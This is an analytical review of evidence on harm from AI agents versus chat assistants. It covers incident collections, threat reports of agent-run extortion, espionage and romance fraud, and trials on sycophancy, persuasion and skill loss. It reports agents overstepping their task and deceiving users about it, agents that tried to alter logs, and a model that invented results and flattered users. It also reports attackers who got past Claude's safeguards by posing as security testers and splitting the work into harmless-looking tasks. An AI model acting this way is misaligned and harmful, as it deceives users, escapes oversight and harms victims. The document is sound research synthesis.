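| Source | Cases |
|---|---|
| Documents that Anthropic published about its models | 21 |
| METR's own tests of several companies' models | 18 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that shared a case anonymously | 2 |

METR believes that most of the 24 cases from Anthropic and OpenAI happened in real use. In 25 of the 44 cases, the agent both overstepped and deceived someone about it, and in five the user might have missed the deception even after looking more closely. No agent in these cases effectively switched off monitoring or erased the evidence, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all. METR collected the cases before the break-in at Hugging Face, where agents at least tried to alter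 logs.

Anthropic supplied seven times as many cases as OpenAI, but this doesn't mean that its agents behave worse. METR could only include cases that companies had published in enough detail, and Anthropic had published more. METR also says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies didn't disclose or failed to notice. OpenAI's framework is voluntary, so the company can still keep cases private.

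Most of the cases Forlini describes come from training and testing, while the incidents with Yue's inbox and the Replit database happened during customers' use. Adding the two together would be a mistake. Companies test agents with safeguards off, on tasks chosen for their difficulty, and then search the logs for problems, all of which should lead to more recorded incidents per task. Customers' agents have more safeguards, but they work with real inboxes and databases, and usually nobody checks the logs afterwards.

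### Why the counts don't give a rate

None of the collections records how many tasks agents did in total. Eighty-one harmful events would be far more worrying if agents had done 10,000 tasks than if they had done ten billion. For the same reason, a rise in reports between 2024 and 2026 wouldn't show that agents had become more dangerous.

It is unclear what should count as one incident. One of OpenAI's first six reports covers 27 occasions when a model left notes for itself. The attack on Hugging Face counts as one incident, though it involved about 700 agents and dozens of servers. Kumar and colleagues also give each event or campaign a single record, however many people it affected.

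The collections also overlap. The Replit deletion appears in both Kumar and colleagues' registry and Wang and colleagues' taxonomy, and both groups drew on the AI Incident Database, so adding 487 to 695 would count some events twice. Each source also omits many incidents. Wang and colleagues compared 20 incidents from one database with 16 from the other, all with "agent" in the title, and found only six in both.

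The recorded losses from software agents are mostly data, money, privacy and working time. None resembles the catastrophe that Bengio and colleagues fear from systems more capable than people. This is somewhat reassuring about the agents of 2024 to 2026, but it doesn't put a firm limit on the risk. If no catastrophe has happened in *N* comparable tasks, statisticians can usually say with 95% confidence that the rate per task is below about 3/*N*. But nobody knows *N* here, and the tasks agents did in 2024 are hardly comparable with those of an agent that can work for a week.

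### Surveys of firms

In a 2025 survey sponsored by SailPoint, which sells software for controlling access to company systems, 80% of companies said their agents had taken unintended actions. This is weak evidence for the missing rate, even though surveys start with a known number of companies. SailPoint benefits from a high figure, and an "unintended action" can be anything from opening the wrong file to leaking a customer's records.

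The share of companies that report an out-of-scope action is also a poor guide to the risk per task unless the number of tasks is known. Suppose 65% of companies report at least one such action in a year. If each company gave its agents 10,000 tasks, a rate of about one out-of-scope action per 9,500 tasks would produce that result. That rate is about 1,900 times lower than the one in five that Zhang and colleagues found in tasks designed to tempt agents. If each company gave its agents only ten tasks, the rate would be about one in ten.

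These surveys also lack a comparison. Employees who use a chatbot or no AI take unintended actions too.

### What a comparable rate would require

A company that offers both agents and assistants could measure the difference in risk. A mail provider could randomly give some users an agent that clears their inbox and others an assistant that lists what to delete, using the same model for both. It could then count how many users in each group recover a deleted message from the bin or report losing one. Random assignment matters because people might otherwise give agents their least important mail, which would make agents look safer than they are.

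The provider would have to follow up with users in both groups. An agent's log records the deletion, but an assistant's log shows only the advice, which the user may act on days later in another program. Some people will never notice a missing message, so the provider would also need to ask a sample of users to review what was deleted. It would then have to roughly estimate the cost of each loss.

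If agents caused a serious loss in two of every 10,000 tasks and assistants in one, such a study would need about 235,000 tasks with each design to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. That is far more than any of the experiments on supervision used, but a company with millions of users could easily collect that many. Anthropic has already analysed nearly a million tool calls and about 400,000 coding sessions, though it did not measure the harm that followed them.

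Outsiders could do little of this without the companies' help. After the attack on Hugging Face, METR called for independent investigations of serious incidents to establish which models, conditions and safeguards were involved and what in training caused the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. Such an investigation would explain an individual case much better than a press report can. To estimate how often such incidents happen, investigators would also need access to a random sample of ordinary sessions in which nothing seemed to go wrong.

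## Reports of deliberate misuse

Agents can carry out crimes that chatbots can only help with, and in experiments many agents refused harmful requests less often than chatbots did. But agents make crime worse only if people use them to do damage that they could not have done, or would not have bothered to do, with a chatbot's help.

Most of the evidence comes from threat reports, in which AI companies describe misuse they have found on their own services. These contain detailed cases of agents attacking real victims, but they can't show how common such attacks are.

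### How the companies find cases

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports that Anthropic finds misuse through automated safeguards and investigations by its threat intelligence team. Outsiders sometimes help, as when a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group Wagner tipped the company off about a propaganda operation. Anthropic bans the accounts once it has confirmed misuse, and later publishes some of the cases.

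Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, presents the company's most notable and novel cases, which it describes as atypical. The number of cases involving agents therefore reflects what Anthropic found important rather than what most criminals do.

The companies also miss some misuse, and they can't monitor models that people run on their own computers. Even their published cases may be incomplete. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages, alongside ordinary websites and social media accounts, so each company may see only part of an operation.

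Threat reports probably understate text-only misuse compared with attacks by agents. An agent attacking a network can make several requests a second, which stands out, while a scammer's requests may look like anybody else's. For example, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) includes a message about golf that a network of scammers posted in reply to a stranger on Facebook, and a request for such a message could look innocent.

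Companies have commercial reasons to publish too. Google accompanied its November 2026 findings with *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), which promotes Google's AI security product. WDBO, an American radio station, noted that Anthropic published its September report while planning to sell shares to the public. A company might exaggerate threats to sell protection, or leave out cases that make it look careless. Outsiders usually can't check because the company holds the logs.

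### Extortion and espionage in 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) described a criminal who had used Claude Code in attacks that may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Claude Code looked for vulnerable systems, helped the criminal break into networks and decided which data to take. It also studied the victims' finances to set ransom amounts and wrote notes threatening to publish the data. The demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000.

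If the criminal had pasted in a victim's accounts, a chatbot could have suggested a ransom and written the note. The agent's main contribution was the work inside the networks, which a criminal using a chatbot would have had to do by hand.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described an operation by a group that the company linked to the Chinese state. The attackers chose about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. They told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences, and they split the attack into tasks that each looked legitimate. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

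Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work. The attackers therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### What "80 to 90 percent" measures

Anthropic attributed 80% to 90% of the tactical work in the espionage campaign to Claude. It inferred this from the number and speed of the requests, and from how Claude processed large amounts of stolen data while writing comparatively little for anyone to read. This is good evidence that nobody approved each step, but weaker evidence for a precise percentage, because Anthropic doesn't explain how it measured the work.

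The AI's share of the work depends on whether one counts time or important decisions. In Anthropic's example of finding and exploiting a weakness, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes, so Claude did between 86% and 99% of the work by time. But people's share of the important decisions was much larger, because they chose the targets, approved the move from finding weaknesses to exploiting them, and decided which data to take.

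Some outside researchers doubted the figure. Dan Tentler, the founder of the security firm Phobos Group, told Ars Technica in November 2025 that he did not believe attackers could get these models to do things that nobody else could. Anthropic also published none of the technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that would have helped other security firms check its account, though it did so for several of its 2026 cases.

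Anthropic's descriptions of the earlier extortion case also differed. The head of its threat intelligence team said Claude had been "executing the operation end-to-end", according to OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. In November, Anthropic wrote that people had remained "very much in the loop" in that case. Both descriptions could be accurate if the criminal gave the orders and Claude did the technical work, but they give very different impressions of how autonomous the attack was.

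### More attackers with agents in 2026

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues concluded that fully autonomous cyberattacks were still limited, but that evidence was growing that criminals and state-linked groups used AI to assist real attacks. The same month, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that attackers were using AI to research targets, deceive people and write malware more productively.

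By September, Anthropic had found spies, criminal gangs and lone individuals using agents the way it had documented in the espionage campaign. Some had downloaded publicly available attack software that included much of the harness they needed. In one case, criminals used AI agents to do nearly all the work of breaking into a software company and taking data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Anthropic linked the criminals to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment.

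In another case, a single French-speaking activist targeted 42 organisations, including European political parties, media outlets and think-tanks, and got into at least 14 of them. The activist then built a service that let people look up supporters of a political movement by name. A Russian espionage operation used agents to rebuild its malware whenever security products detected it.

Google reported a similar trend. In May, it described an attacker using agents against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity company. In September, it reported that criminals and state-sponsored groups were increasingly automating their attacks (Townsend, 2026, *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*). By November, Google was reporting that attackers were increasingly moving from simple prompts to teams of autonomous agents.

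This later evidence makes part of February's conclusion out of date. Agents were now attacking several victims at once, for hours or days, with little supervision. People still chose most of the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. Anthropic also warns against equating autonomy with harm, because a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins it reported.

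Anthropic argues that agents lower the cost of an attack but leave the possible payoff much the same. Suppose an extortionist needs 40 hours to attack a company, values their time at $50 an hour and has a one-in-50 chance of collecting $50,000. The attack costs $2,000 and brings in $1,000 on average, so it isn't worth doing. If an agent cuts the cost to $300, the attack becomes profitable. Many more organisations then become worth attacking, although each victim suffers no more than before.

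This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by comparing attackers who had agents with similar attackers who had only a chatbot. Anthropic's claim that a campaign would until recently have required many skilled people is based on its investigators' judgement rather than a measurement.

### What 832 banned accounts were doing

Guru and colleagues come closest to comparing the criminal use of chatbots and agents. They studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and gave each a risk score from 0 to 100. The score combined the attacker's intent and skill, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. Accounts that used only the chat service scored about the same as those that used only agentic coding tools or only the API, through which other software calls the model.

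That result is surprising, because the formula gave more points for using coding agents or the API. But the result doesn't show that a chatbot is as useful to an attacker as an agent. Guru and colleagues could study only accounts that Anthropic had noticed, and they chose those with enough detail about the attacker's methods. If chat users have to do something more alarming than agent users to attract attention, the chat accounts in the study would look unusually dangerous.

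Four in five of the accounts misused Claude Code, but most weren't running autonomous attacks. About 67% used Claude to develop malware, and only 6.5% used it to move between machines inside a victim's network. An assistant could also write malware, though a coding agent can test and correct its own code. The attackers' choice of task predicted their risk scores better than the product they used. The 54 who used Claude to move through networks averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

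The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may account for part of this rise, but they also saw more attackers asking for help with working inside networks they had already entered.

Some advanced attacks may not need an agent. In May 2026, Google reported the first case in which it believed criminals had used AI to develop a zero-day exploit, a program that uses a flaw unknown to the software's maker. Google based this conclusion on the style of the code, which included textbook-like explanations and an invented severity score. It alerted the maker and may have prevented the attack. The criminals could have obtained such code from an assistant and run it themselves. Google also found that attackers most often used language models as ordinary people do, for research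 and solving technical problems.

### Fraud and false identities

Scammers can get much of what they need from an assistant. OpenAI found them using ChatGPT to make their messages more engaging and less obviously written by a non-native speaker. OpenAI's earlier report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), described criminals adding AI to their existing methods, including a scam network, apparently in Cambodia, that wanted to work faster and make fewer errors. CyberScoop also reported that hackers were mostly using AI to improve established methods.

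An assistant can also supply skills that a fraudster lacks. In 2025, Anthropic found North Korean workers using Claude to fraudulently get and keep remote jobs at technology companies. They seemed unable to do basic technical tasks or communicate professionally without Claude. The fraud did not depend on autonomy, because a person could copy Claude's code and emails into their work.

Autonomy adds much more risk when a fraud requires thousands of conversations. In April 2026, Anthropic discovered a company in China running more than 20 dating apps on which Claude posed as many of the people. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 artificial personas exchanged about 2.4 million messages with at least 25,000 users, who paid to keep chatting. That is roughly 94 messages per user.

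Each persona only produced text, but no person chose or approved its messages, so the system was not an assistant in the ordinary sense. The company still needed people for live video calls. It mixed real workers with the personas, about one for every three personas, to convince users that everyone was real. Anthropic doesn't estimate how much money the users lost.

This fraud was hard to detect from the conversations alone, because the instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary companion app. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, the model's reasoning identified the harm, including when users disclosed serious illness, but its replies stayed in character. Restricting Claude's access to other software would not have prevented the fraud, because the personas only needed to converse.

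### Influence campaigns

Automation also lets propagandists publish more, but they still have to find an audience. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news websites to a French advertising agency that had used Claude to rewrite real news for different political audiences. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but most of the ones Anthropic examined attracted little attention. Anthropic rated the campaign's reach at two on a six-level scale. It had interrupted the operation early, so the campaign might otherwise have reached more people.

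A Russian operation in the Central African Republic reached level four with a less automated method. An operator supplied talking points, used Claude to turn them into scripts and posts, and had a local radio station broadcast the material every day. The operation's advantage was the radio station, and an assistant could write scripts for it as well as an agent could.

Google likewise found in May 2026 that AI had not produced a breakthrough for influence campaigns on its services. Experiments have shown that chatbots can change people's minds in one-to-one conversations, but that does little to help a propagandist get strangers to read an article.

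### Help with biology

The worst misuse of AI may be to help someone make a biological weapon that kills large numbers of people. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices make such weapons.

Hong and colleagues (February 2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helped novices in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people to work with or without models from mid-2025. The AI group did not do significantly better on a core set of tasks. About 5% completed the full set, compared with about 7% of those who had only the internet. So few people succeeded in either group that the trial could have missed a moderate benefit, but it suggests that written advice was not enough to make most novices competent.

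Models have improved greatly since then. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that its 2025 models had clearly been too weak to help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that it could no longer be sure this was true of its current ones. Its recent models have stronger safeguards that block a wide range of biological questions.

Anthropic also described five cases of researchers whose work could be used for medicine or weapons. One user took about an hour to draft a complete grant application for research on a family of viruses that includes smallpox. In another case, safeguards limited a bird flu researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, which mostly helped with clerical tasks, data analysis and planning.

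These were working scientists, and Anthropic does not allege that they intended harm. The cases show that experts find the models useful, but they are weak evidence of whether a novice could now succeed where most of Hong and colleagues' participants failed. A new trial with current models would be much better evidence. Autonomy adds less risk here than in cybercrime as long as people must do the laboratory work by hand, but it could add more as software takes over designing experiments and operating equipment.

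### Where autonomy helps criminals most

Agents seem to help most when a crime takes many steps on a computer and the criminal is short of time or workers. They help less when the main obstacle is finding an audience or doing physical work. The table gives a rough judgement for each type of misuse, based on cases rather than measured differences.

| Type of misuse | What an assistant can provide | What autonomy adds |
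|---|---|---|
| Network break-ins and data theft | Malware, explanations and analysis of stolen files | A great deal: attacks on many victims at once, with less skill and labour |
| Individual scam messages | Fluent and persuasive text | Little, unless the scammer wants to run many conversations |
| Large-scale romance fraud | Replies for a person to send | A great deal: thousands of simultaneous conversations |
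| Fraudulent remote work | Technical and language skills | Some: faster completion of the work |
| Propaganda | Articles, translations and false biographies | Some: more material, but not necessarily more readers |
| Dangerous biology | Research advice, planning and writing | Little so far, because people still do the laboratory work |

### Criminals can build their own agents

If the large AI companies offered only assistants, criminals could still turn one into an agent by adding a harness, as hobbyists did with early chatbots, or build an agent on a downloaded open-weight model. Anthropic found one Chinese military researcher running a model on an internal network alongside Claude. A separate group served biologists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude, and used a competitor's more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse.

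An attacker who moves to a private computer also escapes the companies' monitoring. Some misuse would then continue without appearing in threat reports, so a fall in reported cases after such a restriction would be poor evidence that it had worked.

Controlling access to models could still make some crimes harder. Attackers worked hard to use the best commercial models, which suggests that they thought open-weight models were not as good. Several stole API keys, the codes that give software access to a customer's account, and one group tried more than a dozen ways of reaching an unreleased Claude model without success.

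## Recorded harm from assistants

To judge whether agents are riskier, we also need to know how much harm assistants do. Assistants have far more users than agents. ChatGPT alone had more than 800 million a week in October 2025, according to the Australian Psychological Society. Assistants usually cause harm by influencing what a person believes, feels or decides. A company's logs contain the conversation but rarely what the person did next, so most of the evidence comes from lawsuits, surveys and experiments.

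### Lawsuits over deaths

In August 2025, the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI for wrongful death, product liability and negligence, alleging that ChatGPT guided him to take his own life (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). Seven more suits followed in November, concerning seven people, four of whom had died by suicide. The plaintiffs alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic" (Fortune, 2025). By July 2026 there were about two dozen such cases, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50 (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026).

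These are allegations. Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* that the two companies had agreed in principle to settle several suits, but a company may settle to avoid a trial, whatever caused the death. A saved conversation can prove what a chatbot wrote, but it is much weaker evidence of whether the person would have lived without the chatbot, since people may turn to one because they are already suicidal.

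The number of lawsuits is also a poor measure of harm. Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that thirty complaints filed in September 2026 concerned a single school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. In October, eight American states sued OpenAI on the same day, in complaints that shared long identical passages. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that those complaints cover suicide, delusions, and bad medical and tax advice, as well as agents that committed computer crimes. A count of suits against AI companies therefore includes cases about both assistants and agents.

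Plaintiffs in the shooting cases allege that an assistant contributed to harming people who never used it. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI answered that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

### Signs of distress among ChatGPT's users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated the share of users who showed signs of each kind of crisis in a given week. It also compared an updated GPT-5 with the August 2025 version on difficult conversations of each kind. The table converts the shares into numbers of people, assuming 800 million weekly users.

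| Sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Acceptable test replies, earlier GPT-5 | Acceptable test replies, updated GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 27% | 92% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 77% | 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 50% | 97% |

The first three columns count people who may have been in difficulty, whether or not ChatGPT made it worse. In US government surveys, about one adult in 20 reports having seriously considered suicide in the past year, so any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many conversations about suicide. Replies that directed users to a crisis line may have helped some of them.

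The estimates could also be far off, because the signs are so rare that even a small error rate matters. Suppose 0.05% of users were really planning suicide, and OpenAI's software flagged all of them but also wrongly flagged one in every thousand other users. The estimate would be 0.15%, and two-thirds of the people flagged would be mistakes. If the software instead missed many people, the estimate would be too low.

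OpenAI chose test conversations that its models were likely to handle badly, so the earlier model's 27% doesn't mean it usually failed people with psychosis. Clinicians who compared replies found that the updated model gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones than the older GPT-4o, a smaller improvement than the automated tests showed. The clinicians agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of replies. Still, OpenAI seems to have made an assistant considerably safer within a few months, without changing how much it could do on its own.

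### What trials show about loneliness

The best evidence that ordinary assistants affect people's social lives comes from Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day, and blocked the main services in their browsers. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. The two-week group also saw more people in person, and two weeks after the experiment ended they were still less lonely than the one-day group.

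The effect is small, and Zhao and colleagues found no change in mood or general well-being. Participants knew which group they were in, which may have influenced their answers. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group. Zhao and colleagues got similar results after adjusting for this, but no adjustment can fully replace the missing answers.

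Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, not for company. Some of those who gave it up said they had asked relatives or colleagues for help instead. An agent that took over the same tasks would probably replace the same conversations, so this harm isn't clearly specific to assistants.

Other research links heavy use with loneliness but can't show which causes which. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). Those who spent more time using it were lonelier at the end, socialised less and depended on it more. But participants chose how long to use it, so lonely people may have chatted more. Zhao and colleagues' results give some support to that explanation. If heavy daily use caused loneliness, the heaviest users should have benefited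 most from stopping, but they did not.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) has the same problem. It followed users of Character.AI, which offers chatbots with personalities, for about a year and found that continued use for companionship predicted lower well-being. Only 439 of the 1,182 participants answered the second survey. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a smaller trial that randomly assigned 183 people to chat with a companion chatbot or play word games every day for three weeks. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships.

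A chatbot's manner affects how attached people become. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered one model's internal activations to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. About 2,000 British adults each talked to one version every weekday for four weeks. People who used the warmer versions were about six points sadder, on a 100-point scale, when conversations ended than people who used the colder ones. People found the warm versions more engaging at first, but that advantage shrank by more than half, and a month of use brought no measurable benefit to their psychological or social health.

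Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on how much they sought relationships with users. The average score rose by nearly one point a year on a ten-point scale. Companies can change this tendency through training, just as they could train agents to refuse harmful requests more often.

### Flattery and false beliefs

A sycophantic model agrees with its users or praises them when it should correct them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it made the model flatter people too much. Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford tested 11 models on requests for personal advice and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. On Reddit posts where readers had agreed that the writer was in the wrong, the models sided with the writer about half the time.

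Cheng and colleagues then tested the effect of flattery on about 1,600 people. Those who received flattering replies about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the flattering model more, which gives a company a commercial reason not to fix the flattery. These experiments show that flattery can change a person's judgement of a quarrel, but not that it can cause a delusion.

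Claims that chatbots worsen delusions come mainly from lawsuits. In February 2026, a California court grouped twelve cases whose plaintiffs allege, among other things, that ChatGPT reinforced delusional beliefs, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In another suit, a man with bipolar disorder says that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. Researchers can't ethically assign people with psychosis to a flattering chatbot, so a clinical trial is unlikely to settle how often this happens.

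Measured flattery has fallen in at least some models, but a model that flatters less can apparently still go along with a user's delusions, such as the belief that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that sycophantic replies had dropped from 14.5% to under 6% on a test designed to provoke them. A version of GPT-5 from the same month gave acceptable replies in only 27% of the hard conversations about psychosis and mania.

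### One open argument and eight weeks of hints

Assistants can be very persuasive when people agree to a discussion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI models and skilled people argue for political positions in text conversations. Champion debaters, who had prepared for hours and could win cash prizes, moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. The AI models moved it 4.6 points more.

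The models seem to have won by making more claims, about 37 checkable ones per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted a model to human speed and message length, it made about 12 such claims and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and listeners could barely tell when a partner was making things up.

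In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to an AI model raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, while professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. A fraudster could use the same skill, though few people would call these donations a harm.

The effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again after five to ten months. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months.

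People seldom ask an assistant to debate politics. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose chatbot that 3,160 American voters used for several months. Over eight weeks, one group's chatbot secretly argued against each user's view of a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

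The secret campaign shifted support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation shifted it by 21 points. The campaign's true effect on this measure could be zero, since the plausible range is −1.6 to 3.7 points. On a broader scale of attitudes, the campaign had a small effect of 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

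The main obstacle was finding a chance to raise the argument, which only a third of the secret group had seen after five weeks. Velez and colleagues then added economic news and suggested topics to every group's chatbot, but 40% of the secret group still never saw it. Low exposure doesn't fully explain the small effect. If the whole effect came from the 60% who did see the argument, it moved them by about 0.06 standard deviations, still only a sixth of the effect of one open conversation, so a passing remark is evidently much less persuasive than a debate.

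This is reassuring about the risk that a company might secretly steer its users, at least on one policy over two months, but less so for people who regularly ask an assistant for political advice, because their questions give it a chance to influence them.

### Learning less and losing practice

Using an assistant for a task can leave people less able to do it themselves later. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested this in 2023 with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher on the exercises than those without one, but 17% lower on a later exam taken without AI. A second version of the chatbot gave hints, written with teachers' help, instead of answers. Students who used it did even better on the exercises, and about as well on the exam as those who had practised without a chatbot.

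AI tutors can also improve learning. Gregory Kestin and colleagues at Harvard compared a carefully designed AI tutor with a well-taught physics class and found that students learned about twice as much with the tutor, in less time. They tested students straight after each lesson, so they didn't measure how much students remembered months later. These two trials suggest that an assistant's effect on learning depends heavily on whether it makes students do the thinking.

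Adults can also learn less when they use an AI assistant. In a trial published in January 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those who could use an assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who could not. The group with the assistant also wasn't significantly faster.

The evidence that professionals lose skills they already have is weaker. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. This suggests that the doctors had become less attentive, but the study wasn't a randomised trial, and changes in patients or workload could also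 have contributed.

Agents probably pose a greater risk of skill loss. The Turkish students at least read the answers they copied, but someone who delegates a whole job to an agent may never see how it was done. Losing the skill would also make that person worse at checking the agent's work.

### Wrong advice that people followed

People can make a bad decision after getting good advice from an assistant, even though being able to ignore bad advice should make assistants safer. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what to do. Language models that received the full descriptions named a relevant condition 95% of the time. People who consulted the same models named one less than 35% of the time, no better than a control group using whatever sources they liked. The people using the models often left out important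 symptoms or failed to pick the right suggestion from several.

The models in that trial were from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. The trial also measured decisions about hypothetical illnesses, so it can't show how many people were harmed.

In 2025, American doctors described a 60-year-old man who had replaced the salt in his diet with sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT. He developed paranoia and hallucinations and spent three weeks in hospital. The doctors never saw his conversation, so they could not be sure what ChatGPT had told him. In a disputed case, a Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*.

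Bad legal advice is easier to trace, because lawyers file their work in public and their opponents check it. In 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. By November 2025, the researcher Damien Charlotin had collected more than 500 cases worldwide involving similar invented material. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* describes an expert who used ChatGPT to help write his report in a multimillion-dollar lawsuit. In medicine, no opponent checks for mistakes, so a similar number of harmful errors could easily go unnoticed.

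### How the harms differ between the two designs

Apart from the court filings, most of these harms are spread over many people and slow to appear. Nobody would report a slight increase in loneliness as an incident, and a student may not discover what they failed to learn until an exam. Harm from agents is more often sudden and logged. Incident collections tend to miss slow harms, so randomised trials are often the only way to detect the slow harms that assistants cause.

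There are exceptions for both assistants and agents. A suicide is sudden and irreversible, and an agent's breach can go unnoticed for months, as happened at Australia's Medicare.

Many agents also hold conversations, so replacing agents with assistants would leave most of the harms in this section in place. A person can become attached to an agent that chats while it works. An agent that flatters its user might agree to a bad plan and then carry it out. Where an assistant would give wrong advice, an agent takes the wrong action before the user can reject it, although the user also can't misread the advice, as Bean's participants did. An agent could also spread propaganda more effectively, because it could look for people willing to argue instead of waiting for the subject to come up.

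Agents might reduce some of these harms. Someone who asks an agent to book a flight and returns an hour later has less chance to become attached to it than someone who discusses the trip with a chatbot all evening. No trial has yet compared how lonely, dependent or misinformed people become when using agents versus assistants.

### A small rate among a billion users

The number of people each design harms depends on how many people use it and how risky it is. Suppose a billion people use assistants and one in 100,000 is seriously harmed each year, while two million use agents and one in 1,000 is seriously harmed. All the figures in the table are invented.

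| | Assistants | Agents | Which looks worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users harmed per 100,000 | 1 | 100 | Agents |
| People harmed in a year | 10,000 | 2,000 | Assistants |
| Total cost, at $500 per assistant case and $10,000 per agent case | $5 million | $20 million | Agents |
| Total cost, if three of the assistant cases are deaths valued at $10 million each | About $35 million | $20 million | Assistants |

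Agents are a hundred times riskier per user, but assistants harm five times as many people. When cases are weighted by severity, agents do more total harm, but three deaths among 10,000 cases are enough to make the total for assistants larger again. Because so few cases can decide the result, an estimate of total harm is no more reliable than its estimate of the rarest and worst outcomes. For assistants, those outcomes are the deaths whose causes the courts have not yet settled.

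The totals show where most of the harm is now, which matters to a health service deciding what to prepare for. They are a poor guide to which design a company should offer, because assistants' large total comes mostly from their popularity. If all billion users switched to agents and the agents' rate stayed the same, a million people would be harmed each year instead of 10,000. The rate might fall, however, because early users may give agents riskier work than later users would.

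## Whether the evidence could justify an early choice

It can be reasonable to hold a technology back before anyone has measured its risks, if doing so sacrifices little and a mistake would be hard to undo. Whether agents met these conditions depends on how much people knew, how widely they already used agents, and how hard it would have been to change course later. All three changed quickly between the end of 2024 and December 2026.

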